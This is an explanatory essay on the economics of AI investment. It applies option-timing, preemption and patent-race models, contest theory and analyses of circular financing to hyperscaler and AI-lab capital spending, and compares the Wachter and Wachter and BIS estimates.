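A discovery rate of 10% means a company working alone would expect to take ten years to make the discovery, and a rate of 50% means two years. Companies that think a decisive breakthrough is close therefore have little to gain from waiting. But at a 10% rate, raising the volatility from 25% to 35% turns a race into a long wait. By the earlier paper's formulas, the two rivals then wait until the patent is worth about 77% more than the value at which a company with no rival would start.

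When firms start investing, they start together, so a long quiet period ends in a burst of spending. The hyperscalers' capital spending has followed roughly that pattern since 2022. But good news about demand would have produced the same pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence that the companies had been holding back out of fear of each other.

When volatility is high, moving early can be a stable outcome as well as waiting. If each company expects the other to move early, both have reason to hurry, even though both would be better off waiting. Weeds treats the long wait as more likely because it suits both companies, but each must trust the other to hold back. Two pairs of companies with the same costs and prospects could therefore behave quite differently if their expectations of each other differ.

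Companies have a further reason to wait if they can learn from whoever goes first. In a model of Hoppe's own, the first adopter reveals to everyone whether a new technology works. The companies race if success is likely enough, but if it is unlikely, following is more profitable than leading, and each would rather let the other take the risk. A small change in the odds can switch them between racing and waiting. This suggests that a successful product could set off a race even if it didn't increase the final prize, by removing the doubt that had kept others waiting.

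### More rivals and larger plants

The option to wait tends to lose value as the number of competitors grows. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that with enough competition, companies invest when the net present value is barely above zero. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that the strategies behind this result are stable only if companies cannot respond to each other's investments. If they can, any company gains by investing a little sooner and taking the others' opportunities to grow. Back and Paulsen found an equilibrium for that case in which waiting is worth nothing and every company follows the simple net present value rule.

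Even this extreme result lowers the bar for investing only to break-even. It can explain why companies don't wait for better information, but a company with no existing profit at risk would still turn down a project it expected to lose money.

Companies also choose how much to build. Huisman and Kort (2015), in *Strategic capacity investment under uncertainty*, found that a company trying to keep a competitor out builds more than it otherwise would, because the extra capacity makes the competitor enter later and on a smaller scale. Greater uncertainty makes this strategy more likely. Huberts, Dawid and Huisman (2019), in *Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment*, used a different set-up, in which an incumbent faces a possible entrant, and found that the incumbent invests earlier and in a smaller amount than it would without the threat. Both papers predict that a threatened company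 will act to hold off its competitor, but only the first predicts that it will overbuild. A data centre's very large size is therefore not enough to show that the company building it is trying to deter rivals.

### Spending early to keep the right to expand

In the examples above, the company has its option at the start and can lose it by waiting too long. Sometimes a company has to buy the option first, with a small early investment that gives it the right to make a larger one later. Economists call this a growth option. Pindyck notes that options to invest and grow make up a substantial part of the market value of most firms.

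Suppose a pilot project costs 20 and earns back 10. It also gives the company the right to spend 100 next year on an expansion that will be worth 160 or 20, with equal odds. That right is worth 30, as in the earlier example, so the pilot is worth 20 overall and the company should go ahead. If the expansion could instead be worth 180 or nothing, its average value would be the same, but the right to expand would be worth 40 and the pilot 30. Uncertainty here encourages early spending because the company has to pay for the option before it can benefit from the uncertainty.

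Such a project is easy to overvalue if we assume that a company that skips it can never enter the market. Suppose the company could still expand next year without the pilot, but at a cost of 110. Its option would then be worth 25, so the pilot adds only 5, less than the 10 it loses. The pilot is worthwhile only if skipping it would raise the cost of expanding later by more than 20.

A company that builds a data centre late might get a worse site, wait longer for electricity or struggle to find experienced staff. Rivals can make these problems worse. Sequoia Capital argues that shortages intensify the competition among cloud companies because land, power and labour that one company does not secure now may be taken by another. A growth option is not defensive in itself, though, because the company would profit from the expansion even if nobody won the race. Most of the option's value therefore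 belongs with the stand-alone return, and rivals mainly change how soon the company has to buy it.

A company that only wanted to keep the option to expand could secure a site and a power supply and put off buying the chips and other equipment, which make up most of the cost. But the companies are filling their data centres with equipment now, either because customers already want the computing or because the companies think it too risky to be without it. Keeping future choices open therefore explains only part of the spending.

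### How well the assumptions fit AI

AI investment is largely irreversible, though current prices make it look less so. The high prices that Oracle gets for its older chips suggest that a company leaving the business today could probably find a buyer or tenant. But in Pindyck's example, a steel plant is useful only for making steel, so its owner wants to sell it when demand for steel is low and other steel companies don't want to buy. An AI company that regretted its data centres would probably also be selling when other AI companies didn't want them. Companies have also made purchase commitments that they cannot easily take back.

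This irreversibility does not clearly favour waiting. It makes a mistake more expensive, but Weeds points out that it can also make the first mover's advantage last longer. A competitor is less likely to enter a market if it knows the existing capacity will stay for decades.

Chips are less durable than that. If they last about six years, buying them a year too early wastes about a sixth of their useful life. Their useful life for training the most capable models may be shorter still. Sequoia Capital reports hearing from industry experts that nobody will train a frontier model in the same data centre twice, because the chips will be out of date by the time the first model is finished. Oracle's rental prices are consistent with this, since a chip that is no longer good enough to train a leading model can still run older or smaller ones for customers.

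Rapid improvement in chips gives companies a reason to wait for the next generation. Hoppe describes a study by Allen Weiss in which uncertainty about technical progress discouraged makers of printed circuit boards from adopting the process then available. Rapid improvement also makes a lead based on chips temporary, so preemption is less attractive. But a company loses revenue while it waits. Nearly all of Oracle's AI chips are in use, so a company without enough chips is probably turning customers away, which would be expensive even for a monopolist. Sequoia Capital's claim that a lone AI company would take its time is plausible for data centres meant for future models, but less convincing for those that would be full on the day they opened.

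The value of second place matters more than any other assumption, and it is the hardest to check. In the earlier example, investing now loses 10, so a company that would lose less than 10 by coming second should wait, whatever the value of r. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which adds a catastrophe that would harm every competitor, sets the value of second place at about zero. Tan's reason is that the first general AI able to outperform people would give its owner a decisive lead in every field, including military power. If that is right, almost any chance of losing could justify rushing. But it is a forecast about a system very different from today's products, and the model does not test it.

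In ordinary markets, a company can often succeed without being first. Hoppe cites research by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis on 50 markets, which found that almost half of pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average. Weeds expects a lasting first-mover advantage where customers find it costly to switch suppliers, or where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A company that chooses a coding assistant can often change to a better one within months, so the second supplier is at less of a disadvantage. Switching would be harder if the assistant had accumulated years of knowledge about the company's own software.

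Being second also matters less when a company can catch up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up, depending on whether a company that is behind can leapfrog the leader. If leading models change places every few months, a small lead should not drive anyone out, and spending can stay high for a long time without a winner. Waiting is still risky, because a company may not know in advance which lead will be the last one that others can overcome.

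Companies can see each other's capex and released models, but the results of training runs usually stay secret until release. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a race between two competitors that each improve an invention and decide when to patent it. If each can see the other's progress, fear makes one willing to settle for a less valuable invention, which frightens the other into settling for even less. Secrecy slows this process because neither knows whether the other is close. The fear still grows with time, because each competitor thinks it increasingly likely that the other is about to finish.

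Seeing a rival's investments can have the opposite effect from seeing its results. In Weeds's model, a company holds back because its rival would notice the start of a project and respond. If the rival couldn't notice, starting early would be more tempting because the head start would be longer. Large data centres are hard to hide, which should help companies hold back. But the prospect of a response discourages an early move only if the rival could respond quickly, and a competitor that has not yet secured land and electricity may be unable to respond for a long time.

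## Why an incumbent may outspend a challenger

Most timing models start with two equal companies, but in frontier AI, hyperscalers with profitable older businesses compete against labs that have none. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether an established company or a newcomer will spend more on an invention. The answer depends largely on what happens to the established company's old business if the newcomer succeeds.

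### The profit an invention replaces

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what a cheaper production process would be worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who licensed it to a competitive industry. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and customers buy 14 − p units at a price of p dollars. The monopolist charges $12, sells two units and makes $4. A process that cuts the cost to $4 lets it charge $9, sell five units and make $25, so the process is worth $21 to it. In the competitive industry, the price starts at $10 and producers make no profit. The inventor can charge them a royalty of $5 a unit. They then sell five units at $9, and the inventor collects the full $25.

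The $4 difference is the profit the monopolist was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect, because a monopolist that innovates partly replaces its own profit. Arrow showed that the monopolist gains less than the inventor whatever the size of the cost saving. If the cost falls only to $8, the process is worth $5 to the monopolist and $8 to the inventor.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything for its market. In the earlier notation, q is zero, so there is no defensive value and only the stand-alone return, W − S, remains, which shrinks as the existing profit S grows. Arrow treated a temporary monopoly, where newcomers could enter the market with their own inventions, as closer to competition. His argument therefore does not show that a threatened company will spend little.

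### The monopoly an invention protects

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist facing the threat that a rival will enter its market. They treated the patent race as an auction in which the company willing to spend the most on research gets the patent.

Suppose an incumbent with a monopoly worth 100 is bidding against a challenger for a patent. If the challenger wins, it can enter the market, and the two companies will then be worth 40 each. If the incumbent wins, it keeps its monopoly. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 100 − 40 = 60 for the patent, and the challenger will pay up to 40. The incumbent wins by bidding just over 40.

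All of the incumbent's 60 is defensive. W and S are both 100, so the stand-alone return is zero, and the preemptive value is S − L = 60. The incumbent may never use the invention. It has spent 40 to stay where it was, but it is 20 better off than if it had let the challenger win.

More generally, let M be the value of the monopoly, D the incumbent's value after the challenger enters, and E the challenger's value after entering. The incumbent will pay up to M − D and the challenger up to E. The incumbent therefore outbids the challenger when

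M − D > E, or equivalently M > D + E.

For the incumbent to outspend the challenger, one monopoly must be worth more than the two competitors together. This is usually true because competition lowers prices, which shifts some of the profit to customers. The condition can fail if the challenger would make much better use of the invention. For example, if entry left the incumbent with 40 and the challenger with 70, the challenger would outbid the incumbent. It can also fail if large customers would buy more once they no longer depended on a single supplier.

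Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, shows how easily the incumbent can lose its advantage when there are several ways into the market. If either of two patents would let the challenger in, the incumbent has to win both to keep it out. The challenger would pay 40 for either one, so blocking it would cost the incumbent 80 and save only 60, and the incumbent does better to let the challenger in.

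Preemption is easier when competition after entry would be fierce. If entry would leave both companies worth only 10, the incumbent would pay up to 90 to prevent it, while each patent would cost it only 10, so it could afford to block eight. An incumbent may therefore spend heavily to keep challengers out of a market where they expect little profit.

The auction is also unrealistic because only the winner pays. In an actual race, the loser has spent money on research too, and how much the incumbent spends depends on which company commits its money first. If the incumbent has to commit first, it must spend 40 to make the challenger give up. If the challenger has to commit first, it spends nothing because it knows the incumbent will outspend it, and the incumbent then wins by spending almost nothing.

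If the incumbent and the challenger commit at the same time, each has to be unpredictable, because a rival that could predict its budget would either spend slightly more or save its money. With the figures above, the incumbent spends 20 on average and the challenger about 13, and the incumbent wins two thirds of the time. However, Vickers notes that Gilbert and Newbery themselves constructed an example with simultaneous choices in which the challenger was more likely to win.

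### Why uncertainty can reverse the result

*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum 1982, journal version 1983) dropped the assumption that the highest spender always wins. In its model, a company that spends more has a higher chance of success each year, but its rival may still succeed first. The main result concerns a drastic invention, meaning one so much better that the old product no longer limits what the winner can earn.

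In the first of the two changes, the companies still bid for the invention in an auction, but it makes the old product worthless. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, so both companies will pay up to 100. The incumbent no longer has more at stake than the challenger, because the challenger would take over the whole monopoly instead of sharing a less profitable market.

Now make the date of success uncertain. At a discount rate of 10%, a monopoly worth 100 earns 10 a year, and the incumbent keeps earning that until somebody succeeds. Its own success ends the old income just as surely as the challenger's would. Each company raises its spending until

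cost of a slightly higher chance of success = V − value of its current position.

V is what the winner gets. The value of a company's current position reflects its chance of winning later, its future research costs and any income it earns in the meantime. The incumbent's position is worth more because it already earns income, so it gains less from winning than the challenger does and spends less. This is Arrow's replacement effect again, but this time the incumbent faces a rival.

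For example, suppose a company has to spend 180x² a year to have a chance x of success per year, and V is 100. The incumbent's position is worth about 47 and the challenger's about 29. The incumbent would therefore gain 53 from success and the challenger 71, so the incumbent spends 3.9 a year and the challenger 7.1.

The table compares this case with three others. The cheaper research costs 20x² a year, one ninth as much for the same chance of success.

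| What happens if the challenger wins | Expensive research: yearly spending | Cheap research: yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Each company is worth 40 | Incumbent 0.8, challenger 1.4 | Incumbent 15, challenger 11 |
| Challenger is worth 100, incumbent nothing | Incumbent 3.9, challenger 7.1 | Incumbent 53, challenger 56 |

The first row uses the values from the Gilbert and Newbery example, but the incumbent outspends the challenger only when research is cheap. When research is expensive, the companies expect to wait more than six years for a success, so the threat is distant and the incumbent has little reason to spend money on an invention that adds nothing to its profit. When research is cheap, they expect a success in about eight months. The incumbent will probably lose its old income soon if it does nothing, so its larger stake matters more. A rival's pace has the same effect in the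 profit-incentive and competitive-threat model described earlier.

In 2006, Gilbert looked back on the debate and agreed that Reinganum's result extends to some inventions that are not drastic. But Gilbert also found plausible examples in which the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one and the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

Vickers argues that the two theories disagree partly because of the order in which companies set their spending, as well as because of uncertainty. In Reinganum's model, companies choose their spending at the same time. An incumbent that could commit to a large budget first might still deter the challenger, even if neither knew when research would succeed.

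Free entry can make such a commitment more attractive. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* studies an incumbent that commits to its research spending before any number of outsiders decide whether to join the race. If the incumbent spends more, fewer outsiders find it worth entering, and the expected date of success stays about the same. The incumbent can therefore improve its own chance of winning without ending its existing profits sooner. This removes the replacement effect, and the incumbent invests more than any single outsider. The result depends on outsiders believing the commitment, and an existing data centre is more convincing than a public spending plan.

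### Buying or copying the winner's invention

Both theories so far assume that the winner keeps its patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the winner could sell it.

In the original example, the two companies are worth 80 together if they compete, but a monopoly is worth 100. Both gain if the challenger sells its exclusive rights to the incumbent for between 40 and 60. If they would agree on 50, the incumbent would be worth 50 after losing the race, instead of 40. This lowers the defensive value of winning from 60 to 50, so the incumbent will pay no more than 50 to win. The challenger will also pay up to 50, because it can sell the rights for that amount. The incumbent no longer has an advantage, so the company that can do the research more cheaply wins.

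The profit gap that gives an incumbent a reason to preempt a challenger also gives it a reason to buy the challenger if it wins the race. Gans and Stern therefore regard a licence or takeover as natural. Gilbert and Newbery replied to Salant that an incumbent able to buy the patent could also buy the rival's research resources before the race. Vickers thought competition authorities would probably block a sale that preserved a monopoly, and that established companies were often at least as good at research as newcomers. On that view, the original argument for preemption holds in most cases.

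Unlike a sale of exclusive rights, a licence can leave both companies in the market. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) found that two equally efficient competitors tend to license minor inventions to each other, but not major ones. A company that fears a rival's breakthrough therefore cannot count on being able to license it, although it may be able to license a small improvement.

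A firm may have less reason to be first if rivals can copy its invention, even without its consent. Suppose an invention would raise the developer's value from 100 to 110, and a rival could soon copy it and rise from 100 to 105. If development costs 8 and copying costs nothing, the developer ends up with 102 and the copier with 105. Each firm would rather be the copier, so both may wait even though the invention is worth developing.

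In their 1987 paper on licensing and imitation, Katz and Shapiro found that industry leaders tend to develop minor inventions, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. This suggests that a bigger breakthrough doesn't always produce a fiercer race. If rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, each company could have little reason to be the one that pays for it, even if it is extremely valuable to the world.

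### Search

Google's search business partly resembles the monopoly in Gilbert and Newbery's model, with rival AI systems as the challengers, but Alphabet's own AI answers could also replace searches that now earn it money.

Suppose search is worth 100 to Alphabet as it stands, 80 if Alphabet moves its users to its own AI answers, and 30 if a rival's system wins them. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of development. If no rival could succeed, Alphabet would lose 20 by making the change. If a rival would otherwise be certain to succeed, Alphabet would gain 50, the sum of a stand-alone return of −20 and a defensive value of 70. If the change removes the threat, it is worthwhile once the rival's chance of success exceeds 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%.

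An incumbent in this position might hold back a product for years and then release it quickly when a challenger starts to do well. The delay would fit Arrow's theory, and the sudden release would fit Gilbert and Newbery's. Only the company's estimate of the threat would need to change in between, not the invention.

Reinganum's model fits better if AI answers eventually make the search page obsolete. While that prospect was distant, challengers had more reason than Google to hurry. Now that AI systems answer questions for a very large number of people, Google has less profit from the old search page to protect by going slowly. In the table, search has moved towards the column with cheap research, where the two sides spend similar amounts and an incumbent that keeps part of the market may outspend the challenger.

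No patent would let Alphabet shut out every challenger, though. If it drew ahead of OpenAI, it would still face rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. Its heavy spending in search is therefore probably worth more as insurance than as preemption. A good model of its own helps Alphabet keep users even if several rivals also have one.

An incumbent in search may also be good at using other companies' ideas. Cabral and Polak (2012) noted that a search engine improves as more people use it, and suggested that a dominant company's ability to build on small rivals' inventions may give it a further reason to innovate. If Google can copy a useful feature and improve it with data from a much larger number of searches, it loses less when a rival introduces the feature first. Its users' habits also help, but it is hard to say how long they would last if a clearly better alternative appeared.

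### Cloud computing

The monopoly example fits cloud computing poorly because the market already has several large suppliers. Keeping one newcomer out would help all of them, so each would prefer that another supplier pay for it.

Suppose a newcomer worth 30 would cost each of three established companies 15. A single owner of all three would lose 45, so it would pay enough to stop the newcomer. Separately, none of the companies would pay more than 15, which is not enough. Vickers found that a joint venture could solve this problem, but that incumbents would want one only if the invention did not greatly reduce costs. Competition authorities would have good reason to object if large cloud companies worked together to keep a rival out.

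Older research on product variety, which Vickers compares with preemptive patenting, is a closer fit. In a growing market, demand can eventually support one more product, and an incumbent may introduce it slightly before a newcomer could do so at a profit. A cloud company could similarly build in a region just before demand was large enough for another supplier. This would explain building somewhat early, but not continuing to build at great expense when the existing chips are already almost fully in use, which ordinary demand explains better.

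Another company's success in AI can also help a cloud company, as in Katz and Shapiro's case of a loser that benefits. Amazon rents computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its S − L may be negative. That would change if a competing cloud company got exclusive rights to a model that most customers wanted, because customers might then move their other computing there too, and Amazon could lose business unrelated to AI.

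These theories are therefore hard to test by comparing cloud companies' capex with AI labs' spending. If Amazon builds a data centre for Anthropic, the incumbent's larger capital budget partly reflects the challenger's plans.

### Office software

Gilbert and Newbery's theory fits office software best where AI adds to the existing product, as when an assistant drafts text in Microsoft Word without making Word obsolete. Gilbert describes a model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey in which a monopolist can gain more from a new product than a newcomer could, because it can sell the old and new versions to different customers.

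Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office suite is worth 100 without an AI assistant and 130 with one. If a challenger supplies the assistant instead, the suite is worth 60 and the challenger is worth 45. The incumbent will pay up to 130 − 60 = 70 to be the supplier, and the challenger will pay up to 45. The incumbent's 70 consists of a stand-alone return of 130 − 100 = 30 and a defensive value of 100 − 60 = 40. If the assistant costs 25 to develop, the incumbent would build it even without a threat. If it costs 50, the incumbent would build it only if it expected the challenger to supply one otherwise.

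But an incumbent can license a model instead of developing its own. Microsoft built its early Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, so its existing customers could benefit from OpenAI's research. Licensing makes falling behind in model development less expensive, though it can also leave the incumbent dependent on a supplier that later offers its own assistant directly to the same customers.

Assistants are easier to copy than office suites. A competitor can reproduce a new feature with another model and offer it within months. This reduces the value of developing any feature first, though the incumbent may still benefit because customers already keep their documents in its programs. The theory would fit much less well if AI agents began to do whole jobs for which people now use office software, because many customers might then need fewer copies of the software, whoever supplied the agents.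 That would be closer to Reinganum's drastic invention.

### Repeated rounds

In all three markets, a new model can give challengers another chance to enter every few months, so the incumbent has to preempt them repeatedly. The cost of doing so depends on whether a challenger that gets in can stay. In the original example, entry costs the incumbent 6 a year and earns the challenger 4 a year. If each model gives its owner a place in the market for only one year, the incumbent will pay up to 6 for it and the challenger up to 4, so the incumbent can afford to outbid the challenger every time. But if a successful challenger stays for good, each opportunity is worth 40 to it. With a new opportunity every year, the incumbent would have to spend 40 a year to protect an income of 6 a year, so it would eventually do better to let a challenger in.

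The long-run result also depends on how much each round carries over to the next. In a later version of Reinganum's model, which Gilbert describes, each new invention makes the last one worthless and the current leader always invests less than any challenger, so the lead tends to change hands. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if past research has no effect on a company's current chance of success, no company can get far enough ahead to make the others give up.

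Experience from earlier models can give a leader such an advantage, but the leader doesn't always spend more as a result. Gilbert discusses simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a company with more accumulated knowledge sometimes cuts its spending and relies on that knowledge, while its rival spends more to catch up. A challenger may therefore outspend an incumbent because it has fallen behind, even if winning would be worth the same to both.

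## What total AI spending reveals about expected returns

The models so far predict a company's spending from its situation. One can also work backwards and infer what companies expect from what they spend. Two papers from the summer of 2026 studied total AI capex and reached very different conclusions. Wachter and Wachter took the spending as evidence that companies expect AI to become much more productive. In the BIS working paper *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) modelled a contest in which companies spend far more than the technology justifies.

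### Capex as a forecast

Wachter and Wachter use revealed preference, inferring what people expect from what they are willing to pay for. They assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and that investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar of equipment has to bring in 40 cents a year to break even. If AI becomes more productive, equipment that used to bring in less than 40 cents per dollar becomes worth buying, and companies buy more until the last dollar only just breaks even again. In this model, if productivity rises by a factor of m, companies want m times as much capital. Wachter and Wachter can therefore use the growth in companies' capital to infer the rise in productivity that companies expect or believe they already have.

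The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter treat that sum as just enough to replace worn-out equipment, so the original capital stock was 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, comes to $2,452 billion. That has to pay for replacements in the first year, for expanding the stock to m times its original size, and for replacements to the larger stock in the next three years:

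155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620m = 2,452.

The solution is m ≈ 2.7. If AI-sector productivity rises by less than that, the last part of the investment loses money.

A 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector adds only about 5% to US GDP by 2030, because AI accounted for about 3% of output before the boom. Wachter and Wachter's larger growth figures include one or two more jumps of the same size.

| Scenario | Further jumps in 2029 and 2030 | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
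|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

Only the first row follows from the capex. For the other two, Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50% chance of another jump each year, because that probability expresses the greatest uncertainty. Their range of 5% to 58% therefore mostly reflects an assumption about future breakthroughs, which companies' current spending doesn't confirm.

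The last column implies that without another jump, capex should fall to well under half of its 2027 level, since companies would only be replacing old equipment. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capex instead keeps growing, to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. By Wachter and Wachter's reasoning, spending on that scale would make sense only if AI had made at least one more large advance.

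Even the 2.7 depends on debatable inputs. The formula gives 2.3 if equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet expects its servers to, instead of four. It gives about 2.0 if we leave out the estimate for 2027, which makes up 44% of the total. But it gives 4.4 if only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half continued unchanged. All of these are large increases. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate, made in 2024 when AI was much less capable, that AI would raise productivity across the whole economy by about 0.7% over ten years.

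Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending shows only what managers believe, and that managers may be caught up in a bubble. They also say 2.7 could be too low, because cautious managers may invest less than they should and companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. In either case, the same capex would imply a larger rise in productivity.

### The simplest contest

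In a contest, all entrants pay their costs, whether they win or lose. Suppose that n equal companies compete for a prize worth V, and that each company's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A company that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect a profit of

V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x.

It spends more until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to the prize it can expect, which happens when VY ÷ (x + Y)² = 1. The companies are equal, so Y = (n − 1)x, and each spends

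x = (n − 1)V ÷ n².

With five companies and a prize of 100, each spends 16, for a total of 80. Each has a one in five chance of winning, worth 20, and so makes an average profit of 4. If all five spent only 1, each would have the same chance of winning and an average profit of 19. But any one of them could then win four times out of five by raising its spending to 16.

With n companies, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so it grows with the number of companies. For a prize of 100, two companies would spend 50 in total and ten would spend 90.

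The last dollar breaks even in this contest, as Wachter and Wachter assume it does in AI. Yet the spending produces nothing, because the prize is worth 100 however much the companies spend. An analyst who saw only the 80 in spending and assumed it bought something useful would conclude that the companies had found a very productive investment.

Real AI spending pays for data centres that serve customers, and a company that spends more may build a better model as well as improve its chance of beating its rivals. The important question is how much of the return on the last dollar comes from each effect.

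### The race for a few dominant positions

Rungcharoenkitkul modeled a more realistic contest, in which companies compete for a few dominant positions, can commit money early to get ahead, and can borrow and own stakes in each other. The model's parameters are based on company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which Rungcharoenkitkul calls conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, which is what the technology's benefits to society would justify. When demand for AI is less elastic, they invest about three times the efficient level.

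A contest is less wasteful when it has several dominant positions instead of one. *The AI investment race* cites work by Derek Clark and Christian Riis on contests with more than one winner. Suppose five companies enter such a contest for two positions worth 50 each, and those that miss the first can still win the second. They would spend 13.5 each, or 67.5 in total, compared with 80 for a single position worth 100. If frontier AI has room for three or four profitable leaders, the pressure to overspend should be weaker than in a race with a single winner.

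Elasticity measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. If demand is inelastic, doubling the supply of computing pushes the price down sharply, so the extra computing adds little value. A company that adds computing still gains customers, but mostly from its rivals. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the price never falls, however much the AI sector produces. They therefore assume the kind of demand under which overinvestment should be smallest, which is one reason the two papers draw such different conclusions from the same spending.

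Repeated training runs add to the pressure to spend. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that labs must put every dollar back into the next training run to stay ahead, while the cost of training a frontier model grows about 2.4-fold each year. Labs cannot stop to collect profits, and competitors catch up when growth slows.

Debt makes a disappointment more damaging. Suppose a company buys chips for 100, using 60 of borrowed money, and AI then earns less than it hoped. As with Pindyck's steel plant, buyers would be scarce, and the company might have to sell the chips for only 40, in what economists call a fire sale. That wouldn't cover its loan, though it would have covered a loan of 30. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, losses from fire sales grow with debt, larger booms end in deeper busts, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely.

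BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (first chapter, *Progress and peril*) used the model to compare two outcomes. In "AI delivers", the companies receive all the revenue they expect. In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50% lower and some of the financing disappears. For each, it calculates the sector's surplus, which is revenue minus capex and debt payments, assuming that capex from 2025 to 2030 totals between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes capex up, and can become negative if AI disappoints. The five largest spenders alone would bring total capex past $2 trillion during 2027 if they spend what they now plan and Wachter and Wachter's estimate for that year is right.

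BIS does not say how likely either scenario is. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues noted that share prices had run far ahead of the prices of AI companies' debt. This may mean that lenders are more worried than shareholders. But lenders gain little if AI does extremely well, so they would be more cautious even if both groups had the same expectations.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI lab, and the lab agrees to buy chips or computing power from its investor. In September 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, saying that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such arrangements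 could account for up to 15% of Nvidia's revenue.

Suppose a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on renting the hyperscaler's computers. The hyperscaler gets its $10 billion back and reports it as revenue. If providing the computing costs $6 billion, the hyperscaler has in effect paid $6 billion for a stake that its accounts may value at $10 billion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that the lab's larger training budget helps justify a higher valuation in its next funding round. The hyperscaler then gains from both the cloud revenue and the rising value of its stake.

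Such a deal can still be sensible. The lab uses the computers, and the hyperscaler may have bought a share of a valuable company at a discount. But the hyperscaler's revenue from the lab is poor evidence of what outside customers would pay, because it depends on the hyperscaler's own money.

Circular financing can raise capex indirectly, by giving companies contracts that seem to justify new data centres. It doesn't raise capex directly, because a stake in a lab is not capex. Wachter and Wachter based their $285 billion estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use. If the labs could honour those agreements only with money from their suppliers, the capex would reflect the suppliers' hopes for the labs more than existing demand.

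It is hard to say how much of the boom is circular. BIS counted commitments announced up to April 2026 and found that circular deals and similar private arrangements provide a sizeable share of the sector's financing and future revenue, but the companies disclose few of the terms. Press totals are even less reliable. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorted the deals by legal status and found that totals of $800 billion to $1.15 trillion mix signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent. Even OpenAI's reported $300 billion agreement with Oracle has undisclosed terms.

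Rungcharoenkitkul found that these links can also spread one company's failure to others, especially when a few companies hold most of the links. If a lab could not pay for its computing, for example, its supplier would lose revenue and the value of its stake in the lab at the same time, and might then struggle to pay its own lenders. A company that has invested in a lab therefore has a reason to keep supporting it that has little to do with the return on the next data centre.

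### How rivalry changes the forecast

The last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year, but part of that may be defensive value or income that the company takes from a rival. Both count as returns to the company, but neither makes the AI sector more productive.

Wachter and Wachter's model can show how much this matters. If a share d of the return on the last dollar comes from protecting or taking existing business, the implied rise in productivity falls from 2.7 to

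2.7 × (1 − d)^1.5.

The exponent comes from their assumption about how quickly returns fall as companies add capital. The calculation also assumes that rivalry contributed nothing to returns in 2022. The last column below compares actual spending with the amount that the smaller rise in productivity would justify.

| Share of the last dollar's return that is not new output | Implied rise in productivity | Actual spending ÷ justified spending |
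|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7-fold | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.3-fold | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.9-fold | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.6-fold | 2.0 |
| 40% | 1.2-fold | 2.8 |
| 48% | None | 3.9 |

If slightly less than half of the return on the last dollar comes from rivalry, the whole increase in capex is consistent with no rise in productivity. If the share is 20%, productivity still almost doubles, but the added GDP in the moderate scenario falls from about 5% to under 4%.

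The 20% row also suggests that the two papers may be more compatible than they look. If companies spend 1.5 times the efficient level, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, Wachter and Wachter's method still implies a 1.9-fold rise in productivity. Someone could therefore accept the baseline estimate of overinvestment and still believe that AI is a very good technology. With the estimate of three times the efficient level, the implied rise is only about 1.2-fold. The comparison is rough, particularly for the higher estimate, which assumes inelastic demand, whereas Wachter and Wachter's method assumes elastic demand.

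Wachter and Wachter anticipate part of this objection. They note that in a winner-take-all race, companies may invest as if their future market shares will add up to more than the whole market. They therefore repeat the calculation for each company, assuming that it expects to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. They conclude that the expected gain is large even for individual companies.

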